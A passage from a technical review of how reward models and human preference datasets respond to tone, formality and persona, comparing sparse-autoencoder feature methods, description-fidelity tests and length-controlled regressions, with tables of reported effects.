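The Skywork figure may not isolate formality. All six directions raise Skywork's score, including confidence and hedging, which should have opposing effects. The directions may overlap, perhaps because one side of each contrast was also fuller or more careful. In Nadaf's comparisons of written responses, however, Skywork gave the more confident version a lower score. That evidence is weak because it comes from only two pairs, but it shows why an analyst should test real rewrites as well as activations.

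For Skywork, the steering result also adds little information beyond the cosine, because the score change is between 2.8 and 2.95 times the cosine for every concept. Adding the direction close to the scoring layer would produce this nearly constant ratio, since little computation would remain before the score.

Nadaf separately tested whether the components that contribute most to a score are also the ones it depends on, using three response pairs in each model. In Skywork, the last layers made the largest direct contributions, but on a helpfulness pair, replacing the output of the earliest layers changed the score most. The average rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of replacing its output was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. A large contribution is therefore a reason to test a component by intervening on it, but doesn't show that the score depends on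 that component.

### Looking for features without a description

Instead of choosing formality in advance, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build an SAE into the reward model. They call the design SARM. They train the SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each sentence in a large collection of web text. They then discard the layers above it and compute the score directly from the feature values:

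score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Here z is a feature's value and w is its weight. Training on preference pairs sets the weights and adjusts the layers below, while the SAE stays fixed. The SAE in the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, compared with 32 in WIMHF. An LLM describes the features based on the passages that activate them.

Most of the features that Zhang and colleagues report concern topic or safety. Their weights, in units of 0.0001, include +8.0 for calculations and programming, +7.1 for ethical considerations, and −8.9 for illegal risk-taking. Two other features, guidance and support (+3.6) and derogatory and offensive language (−8.3), are closer to tone.

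The support and derogatory features are each active on more than one kind of text. The support feature is active on "Take care!" but also on a sentence about storytelling technique. The derogatory feature is active on an insulting joke set in a bar and on advice to use aliases and avoid attention, so its negative weight could reflect a penalty for rudeness, for illicit advice or for both. A weight also doesn't show a feature's overall influence, because each contribution is the weight multiplied by the feature's value, and some features are active far more often than others.

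*SparseRM* takes features from an existing SAE and selects those whose frequency differs between chosen and rejected responses. If a feature is active in 40% of chosen responses and 25% of rejected ones, its separation score is 0.15. The method keeps the 128 features most typical of chosen responses and the 128 most typical of rejected ones. It then projects each response's activation onto the directions of these 256 features, and a small network turns the projections into a score for the response.

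The training data limit what this can reveal about tone. They are pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and two safety datasets, so the preferred answer is usually the true or safe one. If the joking feature is more common in rejected responses, that may be because jokes accompany false or unsafe answers. *SAFER* (2025) also trains an SAE on a reward model's activations, but it keeps only the features rated most relevant to safety. The scarcity of tone features in this work thus reflects what researchers looked for at least as much as what reward models contain.

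In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a design that could suit tone better, although they mainly study formatting. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They ran both through reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and broke down the activations with SAEs from the original Llama. They then selected the ten features whose values differed most strongly and consistently between the versions. They suggest that suitable pairs could isolate politeness in the same way.

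Applying this to formality would be harder because making a reply formal changes its words and may change its content, whereas removing Markdown leaves the words intact. The borrowed SAEs also reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in layers 0 to 9, and the formatting features were mostly in layers 1 to 3. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered personas at layers 16 and 20, and *Persona Matters* (2026) steered traits such as engagement style about halfway through each model. If tone is represented in similar layers of a reward model, an analyst would need an SAE trained on that model.

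*BiasReducer* (2026) combines learned features with attributes chosen in advance. It trains an SAE-style network on the difference between a reward model's activations for the preferred and rejected responses, and assigns specific features to length, sycophancy and confidence. An SAE alone would not determine which feature represents which attribute. An analyst could likewise reserve a feature for formality, but would need a way to label formality in the training pairs.

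### How stable the directions are

A persona vector depends partly on the prompts used to create it. *PERSONA* (2026) found that vectors for Llama 3 8B remained effective when different models wrote the contrasting instructions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven types of prompt in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. All seven produced the intended effect on average, but the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, and steering often had the opposite effect on individual examples.

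Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) proposes related measures, including the size of the mean difference relative to the spread within each group. An analyst can compute these measures before using a formality vector to check whether it is likely to work. If one pair gives a difference like (1.5, 0, −2.0) and another gives (−1.0, 2.0, 0.5), their average may not represent formality in either pair.

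SAE features have a similar problem, even when they are clearly described. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared 90 SAEs from three language models. SAEs with better-described features were only slightly better for steering, with a rank correlation of about 0.30. Selecting the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

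As with SAEs on embedding differences, dictionary size (the number of features) and the random starting point can change which features appear. When Zhang and colleagues varied the dictionary from 8 to 32 times the size of the activation, SARM's benchmark score stayed between 62.5 and 63.9, but this shows only that the reward model remained about as accurate. Before reporting that a tone feature raises or lowers reward, an analyst should retrain the SAE with a different dictionary size and starting point and check that a matching feature has the same effect.

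## Describing a feature in words and testing the description

Retraining an SAE can show that a feature is stable, but the feature is still only a column of numbers. To learn whether it tracks formality, an analyst has to describe it in words and test the description on new examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) traces the standard procedure to Bills and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023 for neurons, the individual units of a language model. Researchers collect texts that activate a neuron, ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common, and test whether another model can use the description to predict activations on new text.

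Researchers now do the same with SAE features. In preference data, each example is a pair of responses, so the annotator has to decide which one has more of the feature.

### How WIMHF writes and tests a description

Movva and colleagues draw five pairs from the top 5% of a feature's values, where response A has much more of the feature than response B. They show the pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5, tell it that the responses in every pair differ along a single axis, and ask for one attribute that fits all five. The description has to fit response A, even if that requires a negative such as "does not discuss the environment". It must also apply to a single response, which rules out words like "more", and be concrete, which rules out vague descriptions like "is helpful".

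These rules suit formality better than persona, because slang is a concrete attribute of a text, while "sounds like a cheerful friend" is an overall impression. None of the descriptions that Movva and colleagues list for their seven datasets refers to a kind of speaker. An analyst who wants descriptions of personas would have to change the instructions or infer the persona from several features. For example, few hedges, short sentences and no pleasantries could suggest "a blunt expert".

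The researchers repeat the draw to get five candidate descriptions per feature. For each candidate, GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, reads 300 new pairs and marks whether the description applies more to A (+1), more to B (−1) or to neither (0). A candidate's fidelity is the Pearson correlation between these marks and the feature's signed values. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. The researchers use the candidate with the highest fidelity as the feature's description.

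A made-up test with only five pairs shows how this works:

| Pair | Feature value | Marks for "uses formal language" | Marks for "gives a long answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.8 | −1 | +1 |

The first description has a fidelity of 0.92 and the second 0. Both fit pair 1, where the feature is strongest, so an analyst who looked only at that pair could not choose between them.

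### What the filter lets through

Movva and colleagues drop a feature if the correlation for its best description is not statistically significant. They use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of features under test. With 32 features, the threshold is about 0.0016. The test statistic for a correlation r from n pairs is

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 300 pairs, t has to reach about 3.19, which requires a correlation of about 0.18. A description can therefore pass even if the annotator's marks account for only about 3% (0.18 squared) of the variance in the feature's values.

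Suppose, to simplify, that every feature value is either +1 or −1, that the two values are equally common, and that the annotator always picks a response. A correlation of 0.18 then means that the annotator picks the right response in 59% of pairs, and a correlation of 0.8 means 90%, when guessing would give 50%. Descriptions with either correlation would appear in the same list of significant features.

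The threshold also depends on the size of the test. A correlation would have to reach about 0.31 with 100 pairs, but only 0.10 with 1,000. A larger test estimates fidelity more precisely, but it also lets weaker descriptions pass. An analyst should therefore report the correlation beside each description and set a minimum for it, separately from the significance test.

Movva and colleagues appear to use the same annotations to choose the best of five candidate descriptions and to test it, which slightly inflates the correlation. The correction accounts for the number of features but not for the five descriptions tried for each. Testing the chosen description on another 300 pairs would remove this inflation.

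The number of features that pass varies by dataset, from 16 of 32 in PKU-SafeRLHF to 31 of 32 in Community Alignment. A feature may fail because it has no simple meaning, the description is poor, or the annotator is unreliable, and the correlation alone does not show which. Movva and colleagues treat even the descriptions that pass as starting points, and recommend reading pairs across a range of feature values.

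### Checks with people

Three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 of the descriptions, which covered the strongest predictors of preference in five datasets. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. The researchers judged whether a description was clear, whether they could easily apply it to a response, and whether they would explore the concept further. They did not compare the descriptions with the feature values, so their ratings do not show that the descriptions are correct. The five datasets did not include PRISM, which has several features for tone.

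Another check used the reasons that raters in Community Alignment wrote for their choices, which WIMHF never receives. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether a rater's reason matched any of the four features active for that pair. About 60% of the reasons matched, compared with about 33% for four random inactive features. In one pair, the rater preferred a cycling route because the list format made it easier to follow, and the most active feature was the one for itemised lists.

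The standard for a match was loose in that it ignored direction, so a rater who liked a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". A third of the reasons also matched inactive features, so the gap of 27 percentage points is better evidence than the 60% alone. The gap suggests that the features often concern things raters noticed. It is weaker evidence about descriptions of tone, because the responses in Community Alignment rarely differ in tone.

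### How "uses formal language" can mislead

Suppose a feature tracks only contractions and takes a positive value when response A has fewer of them. The description "uses formal language" is too broad, but it would probably do well in the WIMHF test. All 300 test pairs have a nonzero value for the feature, and in most of them the response with fewer contractions will be the more formal one. A pair that differs in formality only because of Latinate vocabulary would have a value of zero, so it would never be included in the test.

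The procedure is better at rejecting descriptions that are too narrow than ones that are too broad. If the feature tracks formality as a whole and the description is "avoids contractions", the annotator will answer "neither" for many test pairs, and the correlation will fall.

Tian and colleagues asked a language model to write new texts that resembled a feature's strongest examples. In early experiments, adding an automated description of the feature to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate it. After reading samples, the researchers concluded that some descriptions were too general and imprecise.

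A feature may also mix formality with length. Wedgwood and colleagues found that many of their features for a Reddit forum about academic life reflected both wordiness and formality. A description limited to a single difference will probably mention only one of the two, so either "uses formal language" or "gives a long answer" could pass the test. Repeating the test on response pairs of nearly equal length would show whether the description about formality still fits.

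Topic can cause the same confusion. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Movva and colleagues list one feature for "a formal, impersonal, bureaucratic tone" and another for advocating "formal, institutional, and structured measures". The second concerns what a response recommends, so a chatty reply that tells the user to file an official complaint would have it but not the first. An annotator who looked only for the word "formal" could confuse the two.

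Features can also differ even when their descriptions are nearly the same. In PRISM, one feature is described as a neutral, impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions, and another as a neutral, informational tone that avoids personal opinions. Their estimated effects on the chance of winning are +5 and −8 percentage points, respectively. The features presumably track different things, and one of them may be closer to declining to answer. To find out, an analyst would have to read pairs in which only one of the features is active.

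The examples used to write a description can also be unrepresentative. A feature's strongest pairs might contrast a letter to a court with a text message, while its weaker pairs differ only in whether the response addresses the user as "you". "Uses formal legal language" would fit the strongest pairs but few of the others. Movva and colleagues guard against this by sampling test pairs from all nonzero values. Wedgwood and colleagues tested each description on 100 pairs with large values, so their finding that 18 of 32 descriptions were reliable applies only to strong examples. Calculating fidelity separately for strong and weak values would show where a description stops fitting.

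### Annotators with their own idea of formality

The test result also depends on how the annotator interprets "formal". Findeis and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 annotate the same responses. They compared each of ten models with GPT-4o on a scale from −1 to +1, where a positive score means the model showed a trait more than GPT-4o did. For formal language, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.17 with the Google annotator and −0.26 with the Anthropic one. For casual language, GPT-5.1-Chat scored +0.03 with the Google annotator and +0.63 with the Anthropic one.

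Such reversals were unusual. Across all 40 traits, the annotators agreed on the direction in 95.5% of the cases where both found a significant difference. Still, the choice of annotator seems to matter for some traits, including formality. Annotators who compare two responses don't need an absolute standard of formality, but they can still weigh contractions, vocabulary and layout differently.

Examples in the annotator's instructions may help, but they can also narrow the concept. Wedgwood and colleagues include an example for "formal academic language" that ranks "This study investigates nominalization" above "This looks cool". The two sentences differ in topic and vocabulary as well as register. They would be little help in judging two replies about freezing rice, since neither reply is academic.

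Comparing the annotator's labels with people's is a more direct check. Two of the *Feedback Forensics* researchers labelled 101 response pairs for ten traits without seeing the models' labels. They recorded whether each trait was relevant to a pair and, if so, which response showed it more. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched their combined labels on relevance 80% of the time. When both the model and the combined labels marked a trait as relevant, they picked the same response 88% of the time. The two researchers agreed with each other at similar rates, 82% and 88%.

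The ten traits included politeness but not formality. The two people agreed in 78% of cases on whether politeness was relevant, but this figure is misleading because about 76% agreement would have occurred by chance, given how often each person called it relevant. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.09 on a scale where 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If people cannot agree on when a trait applies, their judgments are not a firm standard for checking a model's marks.

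### Cases that a feature misses

Even an accurate description of a feature's strongest examples does not show that the feature detects every similar case. Tian and colleagues call the chance that it does so the feature's sensitivity. If a description says "formal language" and the feature ignores a formal text, either the description or the feature could be at fault. The researchers therefore measure sensitivity without using a description at all:

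1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature, ten of them the strongest and five sampled with weight on stronger activations.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1 mini, a language model from OpenAI, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and its SAE.
4. Count the share of new texts that activate the feature.

They applied this to a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Of the 2,061 features with enough usable examples, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Most of these well-described features were fairly sensitive, but 82 of them, about one in sixteen, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new texts. Twenty-three of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

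Some of the new texts might have failed to activate their feature because they were poor imitations of the original examples, so people compared some of the new texts with those examples. They could not distinguish 79% of the failed texts from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts, so poor imitation explains few of the misses.

Absorption by more specific features is one known cause of low sensitivity. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 1 million features. WIMHF's 32 features might do better, but 32 is too far below that range to extrapolate with confidence.

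The fidelity test in WIMHF leaves out every pair where the feature is zero, so it does not measure sensitivity. An analyst could adapt the method by showing a model several pairs that contrast formal and casual replies, asking for ten new pairs with the same contrast, and counting how often the feature has the right sign. A simpler check is to have the annotator look for formality in pairs where the feature is zero. If the annotator finds it in many of them, the description is broader than the feature. A preference estimate based on the feature might then apply only to formal legal advice, say, and not to formality in general.

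### Starting with the description

Several methods begin with a description instead of a feature. In Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), an annotator marks which response in each pair better fits a proposed principle, and those marks are the feature. The principle can't misdescribe a hidden feature because there isn't one, but people may not apply its wording in the same way.

In Movva and colleagues' comparison, WIMHF produced 43 predictive features and ICAI produced 28. The gap was widest on Reddit, at 10 to 4, and disappeared on PKU-SafeRLHF, where each method produced 8. ICAI missed narrow preferences, such as the votes against luxury recommendations in Community Alignment, and it did not report that LMArena users tend to favour unsafe responses. One of its broad principles for LMArena, "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity", combines several qualities and would be hard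 to use in a study of tone.

ICAI's feature values come from an LLM's marks, while WIMHF uses the SAE's own values, which can carry information that the descriptions leave out. The comparison therefore does not show that WIMHF's descriptions are better in the same proportion. Having an LLM mark responses against WIMHF's descriptions too would make the test fairer. WIMHF also misses any difference that the embeddings do not represent.

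VibeCheck is a 2025 method from Dunlap and colleagues for finding differences between two language models. It also uses a model to propose the differences, called vibes, and then scores responses on them. Findeis and colleagues ran VibeCheck and ICAI on 1,000 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same responses. Neither method produced a trait with the same wording for both groups. For example, VibeCheck returned "Clarity and Structure" for experts and "Clarity" for non-experts, and it is hard to tell whether these are the same preference.

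A fixed list of traits avoids this problem. Findeis and colleagues chose their 40 traits from research papers, online discussions and the results of ICAI and VibeCheck. They favoured traits that several sources mentioned, that worked well in their experiments and that seemed likely to be informative. The list has separate entries for formal and casual language, so an analyst can test every dataset for both. For MultiPref's experts, only three of ICAI's 400 candidate principles passed its filter, and all three concerned detail or practical advice. The fixed list, applied to a larger sample, showed a mild preference for formal language among the experts.

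A fixed list cannot reveal a preference that nobody thought to include, such as the votes against sustainability in Community Alignment. Its wording may also combine traits that an SAE would separate. The two approaches work well together in a study of tone. An analyst can use an SAE to see how the responses differ, rewrite the relevant descriptions as precise questions, and add any tone traits that the SAE did not find.

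Movva and colleagues do something similar when they use an LLM to annotate 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets for an informal, expressive tone. The LLM's interpretation of the description then determines what they measure, and the original fidelity score no longer applies. Comparing its labels with those from people on a sample of pairs, and with those from a second LLM from another model family, would show how much the results depend on that interpretation.

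## Measuring the association with preference, and what has been found

Once a feature has a tested description, an analyst can use the preference labels to check whether the response with more of the feature tends to be preferred. Movva and colleagues do this with a regression, and Findeis and colleagues use a measure of agreement. Their results are on different scales, and only the regression accounts for length.

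### A regression with length held constant

For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, z is the feature's value, ℓ is response A's word count minus response B's, and α is a constant. The researchers first rescale z and ℓ to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts winning among pairs with the same difference in length.

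Raising z by one standard deviation adds β to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^β. (In the paper's text, e^β mistakenly multiplies the log-odds.) If β is 0.4, the odds rise by a factor of 1.49. A response with a 50% chance of winning has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1.49 to 1, or about 60%. A response with an 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1, which become 5.97 to 1, or about 86%. The same coefficient therefore adds about ten percentage points to a 50% chance but only about six to an 80% chance.

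Because coefficients are hard to read, the researchers also report a win-rate change. They drop the pairs where the feature is zero and replace z with D, which is 1 if response A has more of the feature and 0 if it has less. After refitting the regression, they compute two predictions for each pair, keeping its difference in length as it is, and average the gap between them:

win-rate change = average of [σ(α + β + γℓ) − σ(α + γℓ)]

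A win-rate change of +9 points is the difference between a response's predicted win rate when it has more of the feature than its rival and when it has less. Because the order of the responses is random, the two predictions average about 54.5% and 45.5%. If the feature is formality, the more formal response therefore wins about 54.5% of the time, not 59%.

A feature with a modest coefficient can have a large win-rate change. In Community Alignment, the feature for prose instead of lists has an average coefficient of −0.37 across raters, which would lower an even chance to 41%, but its win-rate change is −48 points. The feature is active in only 16% of pairs, so its standard deviation over the whole dataset is small compared with its values in those pairs. If those values were all +v or −v, the standard deviation would be 0.4v, and an active pair would lie 2.5 standard deviations from zero.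 The predicted chances would then be 28% at +v and 72% at −v, a change of −43 points. An analyst who reports only one of the two figures should say which.

Wedgwood and colleagues apply the same formula to choices by LLM judges. To show uncertainty, they refit the regression on 1,000 random resamples of the pairs and report the range containing the middle 90% of the results. Movva and colleagues use 95% ranges when they compare datasets, so the two papers' error bars are not directly comparable.

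### When length looks like formality

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with a formal reply and a casual one. The formal reply is longer in 700 of them. Raters pick the longer reply 65% of the time and pay no attention to formality. The formal reply then wins 455 of the 700 pairs where it is longer and 105 of the 300 where it is shorter. That is 56% of all pairs, even though formality has no effect on the raters' choices.

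Without a control for length, formality would appear to raise the win rate in this dataset by 12 points (56% minus 44%). Controlling for length removes the whole effect, because longer replies win 65% of the time whether they are formal or casual.

Now suppose raters do care a little about formality, so that a longer reply wins 70% of the time if it is formal and 60% if it is casual. Formal replies win 61% overall, but the regression predicts that a formal reply would win about 56% against a casual reply of equal length. About half of the apparent advantage comes from length.

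The length control has limits. It adds the same amount to the log-odds for every extra word, so 100 more words count the same whether the other response has 50 or 900. It also leaves out formatting, accuracy and the model that wrote each response, any of which could be correlated with formality. And because formal writing tends to use more words to say the same thing, a formal reply may contain less information than a casual one of equal length. A developer who wants to know how raters would react to a chatbot that switched to a formal register should look at the result with and without the control.

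Each of Movva and colleagues' regressions includes only one feature besides length, so overlapping effects cannot be added together. In PRISM, for example, many of the responses with a neutral, formal tone (+9 points) probably also avoid moral and political judgements (+8).

### Strength: agreement weighted by relevance

Findeis and colleagues compare their LLM annotator's marks for a trait with the raters' choices, using a metric called strength:

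strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picks one response over the other for that trait. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance. The researchers set chance agreement at 50%, so κ = 2a − 1, where a is the share of relevant pairs in which the response with more of the trait is also the preferred one.

A strength of 0.10 can describe quite different preferences. If formality is relevant in every pair, κ is 0.10 and the more formal response wins 55% of the time. If it is relevant in half of the pairs, κ is 0.20 and the more formal response wins 60% of those. If it is relevant in only a fifth, κ is 0.50 and the more formal response wins 75% of those.

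The researchers weight by relevance so that rare traits don't dominate the results. In their sample of 10,000 LMArena conversations, the more offensive response won 87% of the pairs in which offensiveness was relevant, giving it the highest kappa of the 40 traits. But there were only 70 such pairs, so its strength is 0.005. The weighting suits a summary of a whole dataset, but it can hide a clear preference in a study of tone, so an analyst should also report kappa and relevance separately.

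Fixing chance agreement at 50% also affects the measured strength. Cohen's kappa usually estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator picks the first or second response. In MultiPref, 77% of the preference labels are for the response stored second, while the trait annotator sees the pairs in random order. With the usual estimate, the strength of "is more concise" would shrink from −0.29 to −0.06.

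Kappa equals the win-rate change before any adjustment for length. If the more formal response wins a share a of the relevant pairs, both are a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, so a kappa of 0.29 corresponds to a win-rate change of +29 points. In the made-up dataset with 1,000 pairs, formality would have a strength of 0.12 even though it had no effect of its own.

### Results for tone, formality and persona

The table lists the main associations. Effects in points are changes in win rate from Movva and colleagues, who held length constant. Strengths are from Findeis and colleagues, who did not control for length. For those traits, the prevalence figure is the trait's relevance. The results for academic advice are from Wedgwood and colleagues.

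| Feature | Dataset | Raters | Effect | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | PRISM | Participants from 75 countries | +9 | 10% |
| Informal, expressive tone | PRISM | Participants from 75 countries | Negative | At least 5% |
| Informal, expressive tone | LMArena | Website visitors | Positive | At least 5% |
| Informal language or slang | Reddit | Users, through upvotes | +7 | 10% |
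| Neutral tone without profanity | HH-RLHF | Annotators | +14 | 11% |
| Formal, impersonal, bureaucratic tone | PKU-SafeRLHF | Annotators | +5 | 10% |
| More formal language | MultiPref | Experts (two sets) | Strength 0.10 and 0.11 | 37% |
| More formal language | MultiPref | Non-experts (two sets) | Strength 0.12 and 0.13 | 37% |
| More formal language | MultiPref | GPT-4-Turbo | Strength 0.17 | 37% |
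| Formal academic advice | Reddit forum on academia | Users, through upvotes | Negative | – |
| Formal academic advice | Reddit forum on academia | GPT-5.1 | Positive | – |
| Joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | Reddit | Users, through upvotes | +3 | 11% |
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | Reddit | Users, through upvotes | +10 | 18% |
| Generic emotional support instead of practical advice | PRISM | Participants from 75 countries | +7 | 11% |
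| Optimistic framing without critique | Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +12 | 10% |
| Focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | −5 | 10% |
| Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | PRISM | Participants from 75 countries | −8 | 22% |
| Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | PRISM | Participants from 75 countries | −14 | 20% |
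| Definitive answer | Reddit | Users, through upvotes | +8 | 12% |
| Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | HH-RLHF | Annotators | −14 | 23% |
| Cautious, noncommittal framing | LMArena | Website visitors | −21 | 22% |
| No mention of being an AI | PRISM | Participants from 75 countries | +8 | 15% |

Some of the smaller effects may be noise. After a correction for testing many features, 13 of 23 features significantly predict preference in PRISM, 12 of 25 in Reddit and 7 of 16 in PKU-SafeRLHF. Eleven of Reddit's features have effects of at least 7 points, so the +3 for jokes is probably not significant. The +5 for bureaucratic tone in PKU-SafeRLHF is also doubtful, because nine features there have larger effects.

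The evidence on jokes is stronger when an LLM annotator looks for them directly. Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 mini mark pairs of responses for flippant jokes in place of substantive advice. Such jokes raised the predicted chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. In the Tulu 3 mixture, a feature for a serious tone without humour lowers the chance of winning by 12 points.

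Confidence is more consistently associated with preference than formality is. Definitive answers do better on Reddit, while hedging or deflecting does worse on HH-RLHF, PRISM and LMArena. Findeis and colleagues find positive strengths for confident statements in all three of their datasets (0.06 in MultiPref, 0.10 in LMArena and 0.10 in PRISM). But several of the SAE features describe uncertainty given instead of an answer, so they may reflect a dislike of unhelpful responses. As an exception, PRISM participants tended to vote against definite opinions on contested topics, though less strongly than against refusals to express one.

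Results for warmth depend on its form. Encouragement and emotional support did well on Reddit and PRISM, even where they replaced practical advice. On Community Alignment, optimism raised the chance of winning, while a focus on emotions slightly lowered it. Impersonal, analytical description has an effect of −9 points on Community Alignment, but a neutral, impersonal tone has an effect of +5 on PRISM. Averaging these features into one warmth score would hide most of these differences.

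The evidence about persona is indirect because none of WIMHF's feature descriptions refers to a type of speaker. The closest features concern whether the model presents itself as an AI. Responses where it didn't were 8 points more likely to win in PRISM, while responses where it did were 20 points less likely to win in the Tulu 3 mixture and 3 points less likely in LMArena. Raters may find the persona tiresome, but these effects could also partly reflect a dislike of refusals, since models often mention being an AI when they are about to decline a request.

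### Do the two methods agree?

Strength is hard to compare with a win-rate change, but kappa can be converted back into a share of wins. The next table does this for Findeis and colleagues' results. Each cell gives the share of relevant pairs that the response with more of the trait won, with the trait's relevance in brackets.

| Trait | LMArena | PRISM | MultiPref, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
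| More formal language | 53% (46%) | 65% (59%) | 62% (37%) |
| More casual language | 60% (12%) | 35% (17%) | 60% (7%) |
| Friendlier tone | 53% (36%) | 62% (41%) | 71% (30%) |
| More polite | 51% (42%) | 63% (58%) | 71% (34%) |
| More humour | 69% (5%) | 42% (1%) | 73% (2%) |
| More confident statements | 62% (43%) | 61% (44%) | 65% (22%) |
| More verbose | 58% (96%) | 64% (94%) | 68% (96%) |
| More structured formatting | 62% (71%) | 73% (20%) | 75% (47%) |

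In PRISM, formal language wins more often and casual language less often under both this method and WIMHF. The effect is larger here, with a win rate of 65% for formal language, compared with about 54.5% for the neutral, formal tone in WIMHF. One reason is the control for length. The features also differ, since the annotator looks for formality in general and finds a difference in 59% of pairs, while the SAE feature combines formal tone with non-partisan language and is active in 10%.

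Length alone probably cannot explain the PRISM result. If the more verbose response wins 64% of the time, formal replies would have to be longer in practically every relevant pair for length alone to produce their 65% win rate. If they were longer in 70% of pairs, as in the made-up example, length would produce a win rate of about 55%. The +9 points that remain in WIMHF after controlling for length also support an association beyond length, though neither result shows that formality causes the preference.

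Both methods associate informality with winning on LMArena, at least where responses differ noticeably in it. Using WIMHF, Movva and colleagues report a strong preference for an informal, expressive tone. Findeis and colleagues give casual language a strength of only 0.02 and formal language 0.03, but casual language is relevant in just 12% of pairs, and it wins 60% of those. Humour, which is part of what Movva and colleagues mean by an expressive tone, wins 69% of the pairs where it is relevant.

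The small advantage for formal language on LMArena could come entirely from length, since more verbose responses win 58% of the time there. If formal replies were longer in 70% of the relevant pairs, they would win 53% of the time even if formality had no effect, which matches the table. Formal and casual language can both have positive values because the annotator applies the two labels to different pairs. It might label one reply to a legal question as more formal without labeling the other as casual.

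On PRISM, a friendlier tone wins 62% of the time, and WIMHF's closest feature, emotional support, has an effect of +7 points. Both results suggest a preference for warmth, although emotional support is content as well as tone. On LMArena, a friendlier tone wins only 53% of the time. WIMHF has no feature for friendliness there, and the two nearest features have opposite effects. Leaving out pleasantries and meta-commentary has an effect of +5 points, while giving task-focused answers without commentary or small talk has an effect of −6. Neither method therefore offers good evidence that LMArena's voters prefer warm responses.

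The samples also differ. Findeis and colleagues use English conversations from June to August 2024 and keep factual questions, while Movva and colleagues combine two releases of LMArena data and remove questions with one correct answer. If voters like jokes in open-ended conversations but not in answers about code, the second sample would show a stronger preference for informality.

### Compared with formatting and length

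Formatting has larger effects than tone in most of these datasets. On LMArena, Markdown formatting raises a response's chance of winning by 19 points and differs between the two responses in 45% of pairs. On Community Alignment, using prose instead of a list lowers the chance of winning by 48 points. The tone features in the first table mostly have effects of 3 to 14 points and are active in 10% to 25% of pairs. Formatting is influential enough that LMArena's operators now adjust their rankings for it.

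Multiplying an effect by its prevalence gives a rough measure of its importance across a dataset, much as strength does. For Markdown on LMArena, the product is 0.19 × 0.45 = 0.086. For the neutral, formal tone on PRISM, it is 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.009, about a tenth as much. Much of this gap comes from how often the responses differ, so it does not mean that formality matters ten times less to a rater who notices it.

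Tone is more strongly associated with preference in the results from Findeis and colleagues. On MultiPref, a more polite response has a strength of 0.14 and a friendlier tone 0.12, compared with 0.23 for structured formatting and 0.34 for verbosity. On PRISM, formal language has a strength of 0.17, second only to verbosity, while structured formatting has only 0.09. On LMArena, by contrast, the strengths are 0.17 for formatting, 0.16 for verbosity, 0.03 for formal language and 0.02 for a friendlier tone.

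PRISM may also provide a real case of length distorting a result. Findeis and colleagues find that the response with a numbered list wins 73% of relevant pairs. Movva and colleagues, who hold length constant, find an effect of +5 points for a single high-level response *without* lists or steps. Longer answers are more likely to contain lists, so part of the preference for lists may be a preference for length. However, the two features are not identical, and the 5-point effect may not be significant.

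Whether a response helps at all matters more than any of these features. The largest effect in PRISM is +44 points, for giving an informative answer of several sentences instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. On LMArena, it is −31 points, for refusing a request. A tone feature that overlaps even moderately with refusals could therefore show an association with preference as large as those reported for tone.

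### Human raters and LLM judges

In MultiPref, each of 10,000 pairs has labels from two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, so human and AI preferences can be compared directly. Findeis and colleagues split the human labels into four sets, each covering every pair once. All four human sets and the GPT-4-Turbo labels favour formal language. The association is strongest for GPT-4-Turbo, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.18, above the intervals for all four human sets.

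If formality is relevant in 37% of pairs for every group, the more formal response wins about 64% of those with the first set of experts and 73% with GPT-4-Turbo. (Those figures apply to the separate sets. Combining all the human labels gives a strength of 0.08, lower than in any single set, perhaps because of how the labels were combined.)

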